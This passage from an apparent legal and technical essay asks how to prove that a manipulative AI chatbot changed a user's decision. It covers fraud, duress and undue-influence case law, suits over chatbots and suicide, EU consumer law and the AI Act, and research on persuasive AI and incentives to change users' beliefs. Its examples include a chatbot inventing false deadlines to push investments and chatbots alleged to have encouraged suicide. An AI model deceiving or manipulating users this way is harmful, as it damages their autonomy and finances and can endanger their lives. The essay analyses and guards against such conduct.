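The weights assume that the figures and the deadline were sufficient for Ana to invest, which relies on a generalisation about what people do when they receive both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that reliable generalisations of this sort exist almost only for inorganic physical processes. Diseases do not follow such settled patterns, and human decisions follow them even less. If the objection is right, the NESS test works for fires and effluent but may be of little use in cases about persuasion.

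In the trial where 60% of customers invested after hearing about a deadline, for example, the figures and the deadline were not sufficient to make the other 40% invest. We could add more conditions, such as a customer's income, mood and past experience with salesmen, until everyone who met all of them invested. But the generalisation might then cover only Ana, so we could not check it against anyone else.

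One reply is to give up the general law and look at the decision as the person saw it. When people decide for several reasons, we often can't tell whether they would have decided differently without one of those reasons, but we may still know that the reasons together were enough for them. Some courts similarly ask whether a false statement was "a reason" for someone's decision.

This is close to how people explain their own choices, and it doesn't require anyone else to react as Ana did. But we can know that the whole collection was enough without knowing which parts were necessary. If Ana lists the compliment among her reasons, we still have to guess its weight. And if a technique bypasses her reasoning, as a subliminal one does, she may not list it at all.

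Another reply is to require only that the set of conditions raised the probability of the result, instead of being sufficient for it. We could then call the deadline a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that made the investment more likely, and the set would have raised the probability less without the deadline. This test handles the random bomb, since planting it made an explosion more likely. We can't require the set to make the result probable, because the explosion was very unlikely even with the bomb in place.

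But something can raise the chance of a result without contributing to it. Sending Ana the email about the false guarantee made it more likely that she would invest that evening, but she had already invested when it arrived. Anyone applying a probabilistic test still has to work out what actually happened, which was the hard part of the original test.

Halpern's models can also keep the equations deterministic and use background variables to represent everything we don't know about a situation. We can then calculate the probability that something was a cause. If we think the compliment is equally likely to weigh 1 or 2, for example, the probability that it was a cause is 50%. This assumes that the compliment has a definite weight that we don't know, but it may not have one if chance decided the matter.

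### Tests of contribution

Some legal theorists prefer to ask how far something contributed to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Michael Moore and Jane Stapleton among them. Moore speaks of contributing and Stapleton of being involved, and both allow for degrees. The approach is most attractive when several fires or pollutants merge. Critics reply that we can't understand "contribute" without already having some idea of necessary or sufficient conditions.

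Stapleton has also proposed a "targeted but-for" test, which Wright quotes and criticises. Under this test, a factor played a role if, as we remove other factors one at a time, we reach a point where the outcome would still occur but would not if we also removed that factor. Ana still invests if we remove the friend's recommendation, but not if we then remove the deadline, so the deadline played a role. In this simple case the test gives the same results as NESS, including for the compliment. Wright agrees that it handles the easiest duplicate causes, such as the two hunters, but thinks it fails in harder cases and depends too much on which factors we remove and in what order.

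Wright is harsher about the "substantial factor" test in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law. Under the original version, courts had to consider how many other factors contributed, how large their effects were, how much time had passed, and whether the result looked extraordinary in hindsight. Wright objects that this mixes the factual question of whether the conduct contributed with the policy question of how far responsibility should extend.

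Wright accepts that jurors and judges won't carry out the full NESS analysis, so he offers them a simpler series of questions. They should first ask whether the conduct was necessary for the outcome, and then whether it was sufficient independently of competing causes. If it was neither, they should ask whether it was a part, "no matter how minimal", of a causal process that was actually completed.

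For Ana, the story would be that she read about the deadline, worried about missing out, skipped the checks she would otherwise have made and transferred the money. If she never believed the deadline, or had already made the transfer when it appeared, the deadline did not lead to the transfer in this way. A transcript can help show whether it did, and nobody has to assign weights to the influences. The drawback is that very small influences count. A compliment that encouraged Ana slightly would be a cause of her investment, and an authority would have to exclude it on another ground, such as the requirement in point (a) that the technique "appreciably" impairs a person's ability to decide.

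## How courts treat influence on another person's decision

When someone signs a contract after a lie or a threat, the other side may argue that she would have signed anyway. English judges have faced this argument since at least 1852, and whether they accept it depends mostly on what the other side did wrong.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in law, Tony Honoré explains that the but-for test suits these disputes badly because advice can contribute to a decision even if nobody can show that the decision would have been different without it. The law also holds people responsible for other kinds of influence, such as encouraging, helping, coercing and deceiving. It sounds more natural to say that someone caused a woman to act by deceiving her than by only giving her an opportunity. Honoré asks whether any single theory of causation can cover all these kinds of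 influence.

### Lies

In 2015 bird flu forced Rembrandt Enterprises, an American egg company, to destroy more than half its birds. It agreed to buy 4,200 tonnes of dried egg from a Dutch supplier, NIVE. NIVE then asked for another €2.50 a kilogram, which it presented as the cost of meeting American regulations, though the increase included some profit. Rembrandt's chief executive, David Rettig, agreed to a new contract at the higher price. When the two companies later went to court, Rembrandt asked the court to rescind, or undo, the new contract.

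Rettig said he agreed because he needed eggs quickly, the price was still viable, and he had no reason to doubt NIVE's costs. NIVE's barrister asked what he would have done if he had known that the €2.50 was not a real cost figure. He answered, "I don't know. It's hypothetical. I can't answer."

That answer might have lost Rembrandt the case if it had needed to pass the but-for test. But under the Court of Appeal's decision in *BV Nederlandse v Rembrandt Enterprises* (2019), a victim of fraud only has to show that the lie influenced him, meaning it was "actively present to his mind" when he decided. The victim bears the burden of proof, but a judge will normally infer that a lie meant to make someone sign helped persuade him. The liar can rebut this presumption with evidence, though this is very difficult. NIVE had shown only that Rettig might have agreed without the lie, not that he would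 have. It could therefore claim lost profits only at the original prices, which totalled about €10.5 million less over the whole contract.

The phrase "actively present to his mind" comes from *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company that planned to supply cheap fish to Londoners borrowed money from the public. Its directors said the money would pay for building work, horses and vans, but they really needed it for pressing debts. The Reverend Charles Edgington lent money partly because of this statement and partly because he wrongly believed that the loan was secured on the company's property. He admitted that he would not have lent without that mistaken belief. The court rejected the directors' argument that his mistake was therefore the real cause.

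The rule that a lie need not be the only cause is compatible with the but-for test, because Edgington may have parted with his money only because of both the lie and his mistake. But the law does depart from the test by not requiring a victim of fraud to show that he would have refused without the lie. The Court of Appeal concluded in 2019 that this had been the law since the end of the nineteenth century.

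The court left unclear whether proof that Rettig would have agreed anyway matters. If influence is enough, such proof should make no difference. But the court upheld a trial judge who had treated it as the way to rebut the presumption. Someone who lied might therefore still win with very good evidence that the victim would have agreed without the lie.

Someone can also rely on a lie without believing it. Colin Hayward hurt his back at work in 1998 and claimed about £419,000. His employer's insurer, Zurich, suspected from video that he was exaggerating, but it settled for £134,973 because it feared that a judge would believe him. Two years later his neighbours came forward and said that he had recovered at least a year before the settlement. A court eventually valued his claim at £14,720. In *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016), the UK Supreme Court let Zurich undo the settlement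 because the lie was a material cause of its decision, even though its staff had not believed it. The but-for test would have given the same result, because Zurich would have offered far less if it had known the truth.

Both judgments quote an earlier one, *Downs v Chappell*, in which Lord Justice Hobhouse said it was wrong to ask how victims of fraud would have acted if they had heard the truth. "They were never told the truth," he wrote. The choice of baseline matters here too, because removing a lie doesn't necessarily mean replacing it with an admission. If NIVE had admitted that its figure was inflated, Rettig would have had a new reason to distrust the company, which he would not have had if NIVE had asked for the same increase without mentioning costs.

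English law applies a stricter test when the false statement was innocent or careless. The person who relied on it has to show that he would not have made the contract without it.

Under section 167 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, a misrepresentation induces someone's agreement if it "substantially contributes" to his decision. The person who wants to escape the contract has to prove this, but under the commentary he doesn't have to show that he would have acted differently without the false statement. The rule sets no threshold for a substantial contribution, so it shares some of the vagueness of the "substantial factor" test for injuries.

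### Threats

Alexander Barton and Alexander Armstrong were fighting for control of an Australian property company. In January 1967 Barton signed a deed to buy out Armstrong's interest. He later asked a court to declare the deed void because Armstrong had threatened to have him murdered. The trial judge found that Armstrong had made the threats but that Barton had signed mainly out of commercial necessity. An appeal court in New South Wales held that Barton had to show he would not have signed but for the threats, and that he had not shown this.

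The Privy Council in London, which still heard appeals from Australian state courts at the time, reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Barton v Armstrong* (1973). The majority borrowed the rule for fraud, under which it was enough that the threats were "a" reason for signing. They also required Armstrong to prove that his threats had contributed nothing. The majority accepted that Barton had not proved but-for causation, so he would have lost if the law had required him to prove it.

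The majority also refused to weigh the threats against Barton's commercial reasons. They wrote that in fraud cases a court "does not allow an examination into the relative importance of contributory causes". The UK Supreme Court likewise declined to weigh Covid-19 cases inside a 25-mile circle against those outside it.

Courts treat threats to someone's business more strictly. *Huyton v Cremer* (1998), which the barristers' chambers 7KBW summarises in *Huyton -v- Peter Cremer G.m.b.H & Co*, arose from a sale of wheat. The buyers rejected the shipping documents for not matching the contract, then agreed to pay if the sellers gave up a claim for extra costs they wanted to take to arbitration. The sellers took the money, and the court had to decide whether they had agreed under duress.

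According to another summary, *Huyton SA v Peter Cremer Gmbh and Co*, the judge required illegitimate pressure that was "a significant cause" of the agreement. Two years later, in *DSND Subsea Ltd v Petroleum Geo Services Asa*, a judge cited *Huyton* for the rule that the pressure must be a but-for cause. The two phrases may be close in meaning. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Updates to the Law*, a textbook supplement, describes a case in which the judge adopted the but-for test and then called the duress a "significant cause".

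The party claiming economic duress normally bears the burden of proof, as in a Singapore case reported in *Grounds of Economic Duress* (2001). But courts do not all agree that economic duress needs a stricter test than *Barton*, which requires only that pressure be one reason among several for the decision. Singapore's High Court applied *Barton* to economic duress too in 2008. One argument for a stricter test is that businesses routinely press each other for better terms, so under *Barton* many companies could escape ordinary deals they had come to regret.

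### Undue influence

Undue influence is the misuse of one person's influence over another, often within a family. The Court of Appeal's *UCB Corporate Services Ltd. v Williams* (2002) concerned Christine Williams, whose husband's family ran a garage in Wales. In 1991 they wanted to extend the showrooms to keep their Toyota franchise. Their bank thought the plan unsound, so they turned to another lender, UCB, which required a charge over the partners' homes. Her husband led her to believe that the family was only changing banks, and she signed the charge. The business later failed, and UCB tried to take the house.

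The trial judge asked what Christine would have done if she had known all the facts and exercised her own free will. She testified that she would have refused. But her sister-in-law Meinir had signed a similar charge over her own home after heated arguments with her husband, believing it was a new charge for £700,000. Relying partly on that, the judge concluded that Christine would have signed as well.

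Her barrister objected that if she had learned the truth, she would also have learned that her husband had deceived her, and would have stopped trusting him. The objection again depends on the baseline, because if her husband had been honest from the start, there would have been no deception to discover.

The Court of Appeal did not overturn the judge's finding but held that it did not matter. The wife had to prove that her husband's wrongdoing had procured her signature, and she had. He could not defend himself by showing that she would have made the same choice freely, because his fraud had taken away her opportunity to choose. She could set the charge aside against him, and the court treated UCB as if it had known of that right because UCB had not made proper inquiries.

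In *Hewett v First Plus Financial Group Plc* (2010), a wife agreed to a loan secured on the family home, largely to pay off her husband's credit card debts, without knowing about his affair. Lord Justice Briggs said she had a right to undo the transaction because her husband's abuse of her trust was "part of the process" by which he had obtained her consent, and that this right did not depend on a but-for analysis.

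This reverses one result under point (a). There, the company probably avoids a breach if Ana would otherwise have read about the risks and still invested the same sum that evening. But if she had trusted an adviser who abused that trust, a court that followed *Williams* would give her a remedy because she never got to make the informed choice.

### Patients who were not warned

Patients who sue a doctor for failing to warn them of a risk usually have to show that they would have chosen differently if warned. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on the back of Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%. Canterbury became partly paralysed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a failure to warn causes an injury only if the patient would have refused the treatment after a warning. The patient has to prove this, but the test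 is what a prudent person in his position would have decided.

The court chose this objective test because it distrusted what patients say after the risk has materialised. The jury considers a prudent person's Y₀ instead of reconstructing the patient's own. An unusually cautious patient who would have refused therefore loses the case if a prudent person would have gone ahead.

In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relaxed the rule. Carole Chester's surgeon had not warned her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage, which then occurred. If he had warned her, she would not have had the operation that day. She would have sought further advice and might have had the operation later at the same risk.

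In one sense the patient easily passes the but-for test, because an operation on another day would have had a 98–99% chance of avoiding the injury. But the surgeon's silence had not made the operation any more dangerous, so the case resembles the delayed train caught in a flood, where courts usually refuse liability. Lord Hoffmann, who dissented, compared her with a gambler who learns the odds at roulette and comes back to play the following week. The majority allowed the claim by three votes to two because they thought the duty to warn would mean little if it did not protect patients who could not honestly say they would never have had the operation.

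The table summarises English law, apart from the American rule in the last row.

| Wrong | Required link to the decision | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent or careless false statement | The person would not have agreed without it | The person who relied on it |
| Fraud | It influenced the decision | The victim, with the help of a strong presumption |
| Threat of violence | It was "a" reason | The person who made the threat must show that it contributed nothing |
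| Economic duress | The person would not have agreed without it | The person under pressure |
| Undue influence | It was part of how the other party obtained consent | The person influenced |
| Undisclosed medical risk | The patient would not have had the operation when she did | The patient |
| Undisclosed medical risk (*Canterbury*) | A prudent patient would have refused | The patient |

### Why deliberate wrongdoers face a looser test

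The oldest reason is that nobody can know what the person would have decided without the influence. In *Reynell v Sprye* (1852), a genealogist had used several lies to persuade a hopeful heir to promise him half of an inheritance. Lord Cranworth thought it "impossible so to analyse the operations of the human mind" as to tell what any one statement had contributed. He added that no one could do this with certainty even about himself, and that any of the lies might have been decisive.

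The difficulty of separating a statement's influence from a person's other reasons is a good reason to doubt the but-for test. But it can't explain why the standard varies, because a careless statement is just as hard to separate from those reasons as a fraudulent one.

K.R. Handley gives a better explanation in an article that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Hayward*. Someone who lies to get a signature, unlike someone who speaks carelessly, must have judged that the truth, or silence, might not work as well. The liar could have been honest and seen what the other person did, but chose not to risk it. The court should therefore not make the victim answer questions about what they would have done without the lie.

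Handley's argument fits a chatbot company fairly well. If the company tested conversations with false deadlines against honest ones and kept the deadlines because they raised sales, it made this judgement from its own sales data. It would be odd for it to claim later that the deadlines made no difference to any particular customer.

But the presumption can be wrong about many people. If the deadline in the earlier trial deterred nobody, a court that presumed it had changed every investor's decision would be wrong about three in four of them. A court that presumed the deadline had influenced them would be wrong less often, because it could have influenced people who would have invested without it.

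Critics of the looser standard object that it compensates people who lost nothing because of the wrong. Rettig might have paid the higher price anyway, and Christine Williams would have put her house at risk even with full knowledge. A fraud claim can also give people a way out of bargains that turned out badly for unrelated reasons. Rembrandt's case reached court only after egg prices had fallen and it had stopped taking deliveries.

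The law partly resolves this objection. In *Williams*, the Court of Appeal separated whether a lie induced someone to act from how much she lost by it. What she would have done without the lie matters only to the second question. A person who would have signed anyway can therefore undo the contract, but may get little or nothing in damages. The objection still applies to rescission, since undoing a contract can be worth far more than the damages would have been.

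### What this means for Ana

Suppose the chatbot's operator also sells the fund, and Ana invests €20,000, which falls to €12,000. She satisfies every standard in the easy version of her story, where she had just said she would keep her money in the bank. But if her friend's recommendation would have persuaded her anyway, the outcome of her case depends on which standard the court applies.

She has a good claim under the rule for fraud, because she read about the deadline just before she paid, it was on her mind, and the chatbot mentioned it to make her invest quickly. If the court undoes the contract, she returns her units and gets her €20,000 back. If she claims damages instead, the company can argue that she would have lost the same €8,000 by following her friend's advice, and she may get nothing.

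She can succeed without having fully believed the deadline. Suppose she thinks it is probably a sales trick but invests because she can't rule out missing her chance. She is in much the same position as Zurich, which doubted Hayward's story but paid because of the risk of ignoring it. But she would normally lose if she knew the deadline was false.

Fraud is hard to prove because English law requires that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If a chatbot learned during training to invent deadlines and nobody at the company knew, the false statement might be only careless or innocent. Ana would then have to show that she would not have invested without the statement, and she would fail because of her friend.

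Private law therefore relaxes the causal standard mainly for deliberate wrongs. Point (a) covers unintended manipulation too, but it requires a changed decision. An authority that wanted to make influence enough could point to *Edgington* and *Barton* for the idea, but not for the authority to do so. It could more plausibly borrow the presumption. A presumption of fact changes who has to produce evidence, and leaves the meaning of the condition alone. Courts might still hesitate to apply one where the fines are so high. (Consumer law avoids the problem by asking only what a practice is likely to do.)

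A few scholars have begun to apply these doctrines to AI. Faraoni (2026), in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, asks whether a contract is, and should be, valid if an AI system manipulated someone into signing it. The question matters particularly in England and Wales, where the AI Act's ban on such manipulation does not apply, but also in the EU, where people may sign such contracts despite the ban. Faraoni compares manipulation by AI with manipulation by people, and looks for a solution in the rules on defective consent, consumer protection and data protection.

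His earlier thesis, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024), is about systems that use people's data to affect their decisions without their awareness. Even the loose standard is hard to apply to such systems. Edgington had to have the directors' statement "actively present to his mind", and Ana can say that about a deadline she has read, but not about a technique she never noticed, such as a chatbot choosing the hour when she is most likely to be tired. The Victorian judges relaxed the test for people who knew what had influenced them but not how much. Undue influence may suit hidden techniques better, since Christine Williams did not know that her husband was keeping anything from her. But it depends on a relationship of influence, which a customer who talks to a chatbot for one evening may not have with it.

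### Suits over chatbots and users' suicides

In the United States, families are suing AI companies over the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots. These suits raise the questions of whether the person would have died without the chatbot and whether the person's own act breaks the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the death.

The best-known early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in Florida in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. He had become deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, a companion app. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving that question undecided.

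In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

OpenAI's first point is close to a but-for defence, but an earlier risk is not a second sufficient cause. Many people with suicidal thoughts never act on them, so a history of such thoughts does not show that he would have died anyway, though it does make it harder for his parents to prove that he would have lived. The second point concerns what ChatGPT did overall, and messages urging someone to seek help do not rule out that other messages contributed to his death.

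More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health. In November, a case against Google reached federal court in California. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's plan to kill herself. These are all allegations, and no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide.

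American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain of causation, and then made exceptions. A California appeal court set out two rules in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). If the defendant was only negligent, the suicide breaks the chain when the person understood what he was doing and could have controlled the impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could have stopped himself. As with contracts, the standard is looser when the wrong was deliberate.

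The families mostly allege negligence and defective design, so they may face the stricter of these rules. They can argue that months of conversation with a chatbot impaired the person's ability to resist, or that the company had a duty to guard against suicide. A company will also struggle to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable if the user had described his plans to its chatbot.

Nobody argued that Rettig broke the chain of causation by signing the contract himself, because the lie was meant to get him to sign. Point (a) similarly applies to harm that results from a person's own decision, so a company could not escape the ban merely by showing that that person took the last step.

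## Tests that do not require a changed decision

An authority that cannot find out what Ana would have done may be able to use a different test. Under EU consumer law, the test is a sales practice's likely effect on a typical customer. Some AI researchers judge the technique itself, regardless of the outcome. Others ask whether the chatbot would have behaved differently if it had been unable to influence its users. Each approach still relies on a counterfactual, but usually one that is easier to test than what Ana would have done.

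### Likely effects on the average consumer

The EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under Article 6, which the Court of Justice quotes in *Carrefour Hypermarches* (2017), a practice that deceives the average consumer is misleading if it changes, or is likely to change, his "transactional decision", such as whether to buy a product. This condition closely resembles the one in point (a), except that a likely change is enough.

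In *Canal Digital*, a Danish court asked the EU Court of Justice about advertisements for television packages. According to *EU Court of Justice forbids dividing price into components*, a summary by the Finnish consumer authority KKV, a price is misleading if the seller splits it into parts and emphasises only one, so that consumers get the price wrong and decide differently. The European Commission cites this judgment for the rule that nobody has to prove that a consumer's behaviour changed. The practice only has to be "likely" to affect the average consumer's decision, which the Commission explains as "capable" of affecting it.

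The directive also covers smaller decisions than the purchase itself. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a transactional decision includes one directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter a shop. For Ana, the equivalent might be opening the fund's application form. Point (a) refers only to "a decision", so an authority could argue that the deadline changed a smaller one, such as whether to read the fund's risk document, even if her friend's recommendation would have led her to invest anyway. But the decision also has to cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and skipping the document harmed her only if reading it would have changed what she did next. The authority therefore still faces the but-for question when it has to prove harm.

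The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This is a legal standard, not a statistical one, so an authority does not have to show that a practice would mislead any particular percentage of people. The European Commission notes that the Court of Justice clarified the standard in *Compass Banca* (2024), accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A practice can also break the directive even if it reaches only one person. In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court held that a telecoms company could engage in a misleading practice by giving wrong information to a single subscriber.

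This standard resolves the problem raised by Ana's friend. If one customer in five has a friend whose recommendation would have been enough, the average customer has no such friend. The deadline can change the average customer's decision, so the company can't excuse the lie by showing that one customer had another reason to invest.

The test's reach depends heavily on whether "likely" means "capable". In the trial where a deadline raised investment from 45% to 60%, between 15% and 55% of customers invested only because of the deadline. If "likely" meant "more likely than not", the deadline would fail the test unless it also drove away more than 35% of customers who would otherwise have invested, which is hard to believe. If "likely" means "capable", the deadline passes, but so does nearly every sales technique that has worked on anyone. Whether a practice is prohibited would then depend mostly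 on the requirement that it be misleading or otherwise unfair.

The average consumer may also decide differently from Ana. If she is unusually trusting, and a reasonably careful customer would have checked the closing date, the company can argue that its lie was not likely to change the average customer's decision. The patient in *Canterbury* faced a similar problem because the court asked what a prudent patient would have decided.

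### The Commission's version for AI

The European Commission uses the directive as a "source of inspiration" for point (a). It describes material distortion as causing people to behave or decide in a way they otherwise would not have. But it asks authorities to assess whether a technique is likely to appreciably impair the decision-making of an average individual in the targeted group, a test that does not mention a changed decision.

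There must be a plausible causal link between the technique and its effects, but the effects need not have happened. The authority needs sufficient indication that the effects are likely or that the system can produce them. It can draw on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life. A trial comparing deadlines with no deadlines would be good evidence, even if Ana never took part.

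One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise without resting or drinking water. The chatbot falls under the ban if certain users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice, when they would not otherwise have done so, and to suffer serious harm such as a heart attack. The Commission says that the chatbot's capability is enough if the provider has not taken appropriate steps to prevent the harm. The example still includes a counterfactual, but it concerns users whom the provider could expect to exist, and nobody has to identify a particular user.

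The average individual is a less useful standard when a system treats everyone differently. Suppose the chatbot learns that Ana is afraid of depending on her children in old age, and sends only her a message about that fear. The Commission allows authorities to examine such cases from the perspective of the specific person. They would ask how far the system can undermine her autonomy, and whether significant harm has occurred or is likely. Her friend is still irrelevant to the question about autonomy. But the authority's best evidence, a trial on other customers, may reveal little about a message written for Ana alone.

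The company might instead rely on another passage, under which an authority should disregard distorted behaviour and harm that result from factors outside the AI system that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life. Ana's friend is outside the system, but a company can foresee that some customers will have such friends. More importantly, the passage applies to behaviour that *results from* outside factors. If the recommendation and the deadline would each have been enough to make Ana invest, we can't use the passage to decide which of them produced her investment, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

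### Can "causing" mean "capable of causing"?

Point (a) applies only if a technique impairs people's ability to decide, "thereby causing" them to take a different decision. The Commission's reading favours authorities, and a company facing a large fine would challenge it.

The history of the wording supports the company's position. Article 2 of the 2005 directive defines material distortion in nearly the same words as the AI Act, including "thereby causing". Article 5 of the directive prohibits unfair practices that materially distort consumers' behaviour or are *likely* to do so. The AI Act adopted the definition but refers to likelihood only for the harm. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, which fits poorly with reading "causing" as "capable of causing".

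The authority has good arguments too. Under Recital 29, the ban on manipulation complements the directive, and two laws that share so much wording should work together. The ban also applies when a company places a system on the market, which can happen before anyone has used it. If the ban required a decision to have changed already, an authority could not act until customers had been manipulated.

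Point (a) covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. If "thereby causing" describes part of the technique's objective, a system with that objective could break the ban before anyone has taken a decision. This reading makes sense of the rule on placing systems on the market. It works less well for techniques that are unlawful only because of their effect, since there is no effect until behaviour changes.

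For those techniques, the authority can most safely rely on the trial, which shows that deadlines changed some decisions but does not identify which ones. It can then accept the ordinary meaning of "causing" without deciding whether a deadline changed Ana's decision.

### Presumptions in product liability

Lawmakers can also keep the causal question but shift the burden of proof. The EU did this in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, including software such as AI systems. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

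Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10, however, a court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It can also presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The court presumes the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

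This could matter a lot in a European case like those over chatbots and suicide. Suppose a court finds that a companion chatbot is defective because it encourages suicidal thoughts. If a user died by suicide, the court would presume that the defect caused the death, because suicide is the kind of damage one would expect from that defect. The company would then have to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the user would have died anyway. The presumption adds no evidence about what would have happened without the defect, but it means the company loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

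The directive would not help Ana recover her savings. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial losses. Even if it did cover them, a company might still rebut the presumption by proving what Ana would have done on her friend's recommendation.

### Judging the technique

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harm from process harm. Outcome harm results from what people come to believe or do, and both honest persuasion and manipulation can lead to it. Process harm results from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's autonomy or ability to reason. On this view, Ana has been wronged if the deadline led her to decide in a panic, even if she would have bought the same fund anyway and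 it later makes her rich.

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend looking at the process partly because many other causes influence outcomes, which makes problems with outcomes harder to fix. Outcomes also vary from person to person. An AI system that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. People tend to agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is harmful. Someone whose reasoning is impaired is also more likely to choose badly, so preventing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes.

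Consumer law already contains a test of this sort that fits Ana's case well. An annex to the 2005 directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time, in order to rush consumers into a decision and deprive them of the chance to make an informed choice. If the company that runs the chatbot also sells the fund, the false midnight deadline looks like a clear example. An authority applying the annex does not have to ask what Ana or the average consumer would have done without the deadline.

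Such a list works for familiar tricks, but it is harder to write one that covers everything a language model might try. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore offer a general definition. An output is manipulative if, by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change beliefs, preferences or behaviour in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Here too, the effects need only be likely. To apply the definition, we have to compare how people reason after reading the output with how they would reason without it, which in Ana's case means looking at the thinking that led to her decision instead of the decision itself.

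This leaves it unclear what to say about manipulation that fails. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, write that manipulation "always creates process harm". They measure that harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's replies. In the version where Ana sees through the deadline and spends the weekend studying the fund, this count would include the deadline, even though it made her more careful. We can say the company behaved badly by trying to rush her, but it is odd to say it damaged her ability to reason.

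A process test can also miss influences that do serious damage. Honest persuasion can still lead people into bad decisions when they lack a crucial fact, so Ana could lose all her savings after reading only accurate figures. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation by itself but warn that it makes manipulative strategies more effective. If the chatbot sends Ana accurate figures when she is most tired, someone who checks its messages one by one may find nothing wrong.

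Real persuasion often combines legitimate and manipulative methods. A fitness coach may present good evidence about exercise while shaming a client about his body. Under a process test, the shaming can be judged wrong whether or not the evidence alone would have persuaded him. Under point (a), though, proof that the chatbot used a manipulative technique does not establish that anyone decided differently or was likely to suffer significant harm.

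### Incentives to change the user

Another approach is to ask what a system gains by influencing people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this with causal influence diagrams, which add decisions and rewards to the causal models described earlier. Let *D* be what the chatbot writes, *X* what the customer believes about the fund's closing date, and *U* the chatbot's reward in training. If the company rewards the chatbot for sales, there is a path from *D* through *X* to *U*, because the message affects the belief, the belief affects whether the customer invests, and investing brings a reward.

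Everitt and colleagues call the resulting incentive an instrumental control incentive, where an earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), used the shorter term "control incentive". It exists if, under every policy that earns the highest expected reward,

E[*U* with *X* as it would be after message *d*] ≠ E[*U*],

where *d* is some other message the chatbot could have sent. Suppose the best policy is to mention the deadline, and each investment earns a reward of 1. With the deadline, 60% of customers invest, so the expected reward is 0.60. Now imagine that the chatbot still mentions the deadline, but customers' beliefs about the closing date stay as they would have been if it had said nothing about dates. If only 45% then invest, the expected reward is 0.45. The difference shows that the chatbot benefits from changing what customers believe about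 the date.

We can work this out without knowing anything about Ana or her friend. But an incentive is weak evidence about what happened to Ana. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little data or training. They add that a system can also manipulate by chance, without an incentive. A chatbot that was never rewarded for sales may also copy a false deadline from sales pages in its training data, and Ana would read the same sentence and might make the same transfer.

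Everitt and colleagues also suggest how to remove such an incentive. In their example, a recommender earns rewards for clicks and can get more clicks by changing users' opinions. They would instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. Similarly, Ana's company could reward its chatbot for the predicted chance that a customer would invest if her beliefs about the closing date had not changed. The chatbot would then earn no reward from changing those beliefs by inventing a deadline.

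Even without an incentive to do so, the chatbot could still influence the belief as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues' definition deliberately leaves out side effects. Critics of the method have raised another problem, which arises when a message changes several beliefs at once. Suppose the deadline makes customers think that the fund is about to close and also that it must be popular. When the company calculates the reward, it resets the belief about the date but not the belief about popularity. If the two beliefs always change together, the company has no data on what people do when only one of them has changed. Its prediction model may attribute all the extra sales to popularity, and the chatbot would then get as much reward from inventing deadlines as before.

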